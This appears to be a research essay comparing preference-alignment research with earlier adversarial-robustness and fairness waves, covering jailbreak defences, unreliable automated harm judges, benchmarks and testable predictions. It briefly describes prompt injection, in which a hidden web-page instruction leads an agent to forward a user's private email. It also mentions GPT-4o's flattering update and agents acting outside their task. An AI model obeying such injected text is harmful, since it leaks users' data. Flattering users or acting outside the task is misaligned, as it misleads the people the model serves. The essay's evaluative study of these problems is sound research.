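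Problems also become harder to define as they get closer to severe harm. "Unlearning" originally meant removing one record from a model so that the result was indistinguishable from a model trained without it. That goal is exact, and some methods achieve it. Risk researchers now want to remove all information about making biological weapons from a model while leaving its knowledge of biology intact, but nobody can define the boundary between the two precisely.

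Rando and colleagues first published the paper in 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. By then Rando and Carlini had both moved to Anthropic. The argument changed much less than the title. In the abstract, the phrase "may fail", about another decade of work, became "may be failing", and the rest is almost identical. The case studies are shorter and the newest works cited are from 2025, so the new version restates the prediction without testing it.

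The new title is also too strong. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in ordinary use, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most automated attacks, which is progress in ordinary use. A few people still beat the company's public challenge, which is the worst case Rando and colleagues mean.

### Judges that cannot tell what is harmful

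In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues made a similar feature-by-feature comparison of old and new robustness research. They were more hopeful, because researchers could adopt the simpler objectives and more careful tests they recommended. They also promised to look back after a year to see whether the field had improved, but no such retrospective seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Some of their advice has had an effect. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of language models, cites their paper and gives researchers shared versions of the main attacks. Leo Schwinn and others then used it in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested the automated judges that most of this research relies on.

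The study applied five attack methods to four freely available models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One automated judge flagged answers as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers. They agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, but the counts are clear.) On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better on average than chance.

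The judges would do better in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many harmless answers that the same judge had classified correctly. The result matters most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms, and the researcher will almost certainly record a successful attack.

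In the older wave, weak attacks made image defences look better than they were. Unreliable judges have the opposite effect, making attacks on language models look more effective than they are, so some models may be safer than published results suggest. Researchers could still waste years trying to improve scores from such judges, because they cannot tell a better attack from one that is only better at confusing the judge.

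Reporting is poor too. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), an audit of papers on language-model security, found that 73.6% of them did not make clear exactly which model version the researchers had used. In 47%, the researchers drew conclusions about some models from tests on others.

### A cleaner benchmark as the cure and the cause

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a new benchmark, ReliableBench, made up of requests that judges assess more consistently, as Schwinn and colleagues had advised. The drawback is that explicit violence is easier to judge than subtle propaganda, so a benchmark chosen for agreement tends to keep the violence and drop the propaganda, regardless of which does more harm. Robustness researchers made a similar choice when they settled on small pixel changes.

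Critics of all three waves blame this kind of choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the field for concentrating on mathematical parts such as the reward function, and argues that this narrow framing helps companies avoid accountability. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) objects more mildly that fairness metrics favour what people can measure and cannot replace judgement about which metric to use or what to do for those harmed. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) objects to the data, because a system fitted to observed human behaviour also picks up human biases.

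Both concerns are valid because they describe different failures. Schwinn and colleagues worry about unreliable scores, which a cleaner benchmark would help fix. The critics worry that reliable scores may measure the wrong thing, and a cleaner benchmark could make that problem worse by attracting more people to it. Researchers can't tell whether they are measuring the wrong thing while their scores are unreliable, which is a reason to fix the measurements first, provided that they don't then forget what they left out.

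Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in every paper whether they are studying a real security problem or a version simplified to aid understanding. Jha and colleagues similarly ask researchers to call their measures "alignment proxies", so that nobody mistakes them for the ideal. Gilmer and colleagues gave robustness researchers much the same advice in 2018. People were still repeating it in 2026, which suggests that such requests don't work.

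For some harms, researchers have little need to trade a clear score for a relevant one. One example is prompt injection, where an instruction is hidden in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, such as an order to forward the user's private email. A computer can check whether the agent sent the email, and sending it is itself the harm. Rando and colleagues note, however, that realistic tests of this kind take a lot of resources to build, and that attackers can hide instructions in countless ways.

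### Safe exploration, side effects and interpretability

If benchmarks cause booms, research on safe exploration and side effects should have boomed, because both problems were listed in *Concrete Problems* and soon had benchmarks. In 2017 DeepMind researchers published AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny game-like environments. In one of them, an agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner where it would be permanently stuck. The agent sees one score, while a second, hidden score records whether it behaved as intended. Two standard learning agents did badly. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots carry out tasks while keeping collisions and similar accidents below a limit.

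These benchmarks led to a specialty, but apparently not to a wave of research. Researchers kept working on robots with safety limits, and others released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. But neither subject is among the four largest areas in the 2026 classification of conference papers on AI safety. That classification centres on advanced models and may have put simulated robots in another class, so it could understate the amount of this research.

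Fujimura's idea of a standardized package helps to explain the difference. Until 2021, most laboratories had to buy a licence for the physics simulator that Safety Gym ran on. The gridworlds were free, but so small that success in them impressed few people outside the field. Neither benchmark was associated with a scandal like COMPAS or a product like ChatGPT that could bring in newcomers.

Interpretability, by contrast, is the largest area in the same classification and grew without one agreed score. Its benchmarks measure many different things. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, and SAEBench (2025) rates them on eight measures. SAEBench found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical results.

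Researchers had open models, shared software and ready-made autoencoders to download, so interpretability had most of the package but no leaderboard. AxBench, another 2025 benchmark, found that writing a good prompt steered a model's answers better than sparse autoencoders did. This resembles the finding that a fairness method from 2016 could match its successors.

A benchmark therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a boom, and researchers can neglect simple baselines even when they aren't competing on a single score. This weakens the argument from analogy, in which the benchmark causes the trouble. Easy, publishable experiments explain these cases better. Preference alignment has had plenty of them, so the prediction still stands, but replacing the field's benchmarks would not be enough to prevent the predicted outcome.

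### Differences that could break the analogy

A company will probably lose customers if its chatbot insults people or leaks their email, so developers have a reason to keep working on preference alignment after academics lose interest. They had no such reason to work on adversarial examples, since no company lost customers because a classifier mistook an altered image of a frog for a truck. Chatbot developers also learn quickly when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o within days. But commercial pressure only encourages them to fix what customers notice and dislike, and many customers had liked the flattery.

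Alignment also came from people who had severe risks in mind. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on keeping control of very capable future systems, and other researchers later gave it broader meanings. The inventors of RLHF presented it as a first step, so they are less likely than most to mistake a high win rate for success. Newcomers did not necessarily share that caution. The analogy with the older waves therefore fits university papers on new DPO variants better than it fits the safety teams at large companies.

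Preference alignment may also be replaced before it has time to stagnate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Many researchers switched to such verifiable rewards. The closest available measure of this trend is a count in *Paper Espresso*, in which GRPO, the algorithm used for R1, had overtaken RLHF by early 2025, though GRPO also works with human preferences. Safety researchers adopted GRPO too. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) used it to cut the average rate of safety errors by 16 to 30 percentage points in models of five sizes. The paper tested resistance to attack with HarmBench requests and four attack methods, all from 2023, so in this case at least, the training method had changed faster than the test.

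### Four predictions that could fail

The history of the older waves supports four definite predictions about preference alignment. The broader prediction that it "will go the same way" is too vague to be wrong, because some score will always stop improving somewhere.

By the end of 2027, language-model defences will do badly in another independent test. If a team picks at least ten defences from the 2026 editions of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, without regard to how weak they look, and adapts its attacks to each, it should get past more than half of them in at least half of its attempts. In three earlier tests, two on images and one on language models, the attackers got past most or all of the defences. If half or more of the new defences hold, the prediction is wrong, and language-model researchers will have learned something that image researchers did not.

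No variant of DPO published before 2026 will prove much better than DPO itself. This prediction also runs to the end of 2027. A fair comparison would give DPO and at least five variants the same data, starting models and tuning effort, and would use human judges to avoid the known biases of automated ones. A variant that beats DPO by more than five percentage points in win rate on two different starting models would refute the prediction. The main reasons to expect a small gap are the fairness comparison by Cruz and Hardt and the similar results already available for preference methods.

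Reporting should improve even if results don't. Researchers working on image defences made adaptive attacks routine in about three years, though the defences kept failing. If language-model researchers learn as fast, a repeat of the *Chasing Shadows* audit on papers from 2028 will find that fewer than half leave the model's version unclear, down from 73.6%. A figure of half or more would refute this prediction. It is the only one of the four predictions for which the older waves give grounds for optimism, but better reporting would be little evidence of safety.

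The last prediction, about harm, is that the models chat users prefer will not be much better at staying within their instructions when they work as agents, after controlling for general capability. Testing this would require at least twenty models released in 2027, their ratings from human chat comparisons, and a count of how often each one takes actions outside its task. A correlation of 0.5 or more between higher ratings and fewer such actions, published by the end of 2028, would refute the prediction. With twenty models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong only once or twice in a hundred tests.
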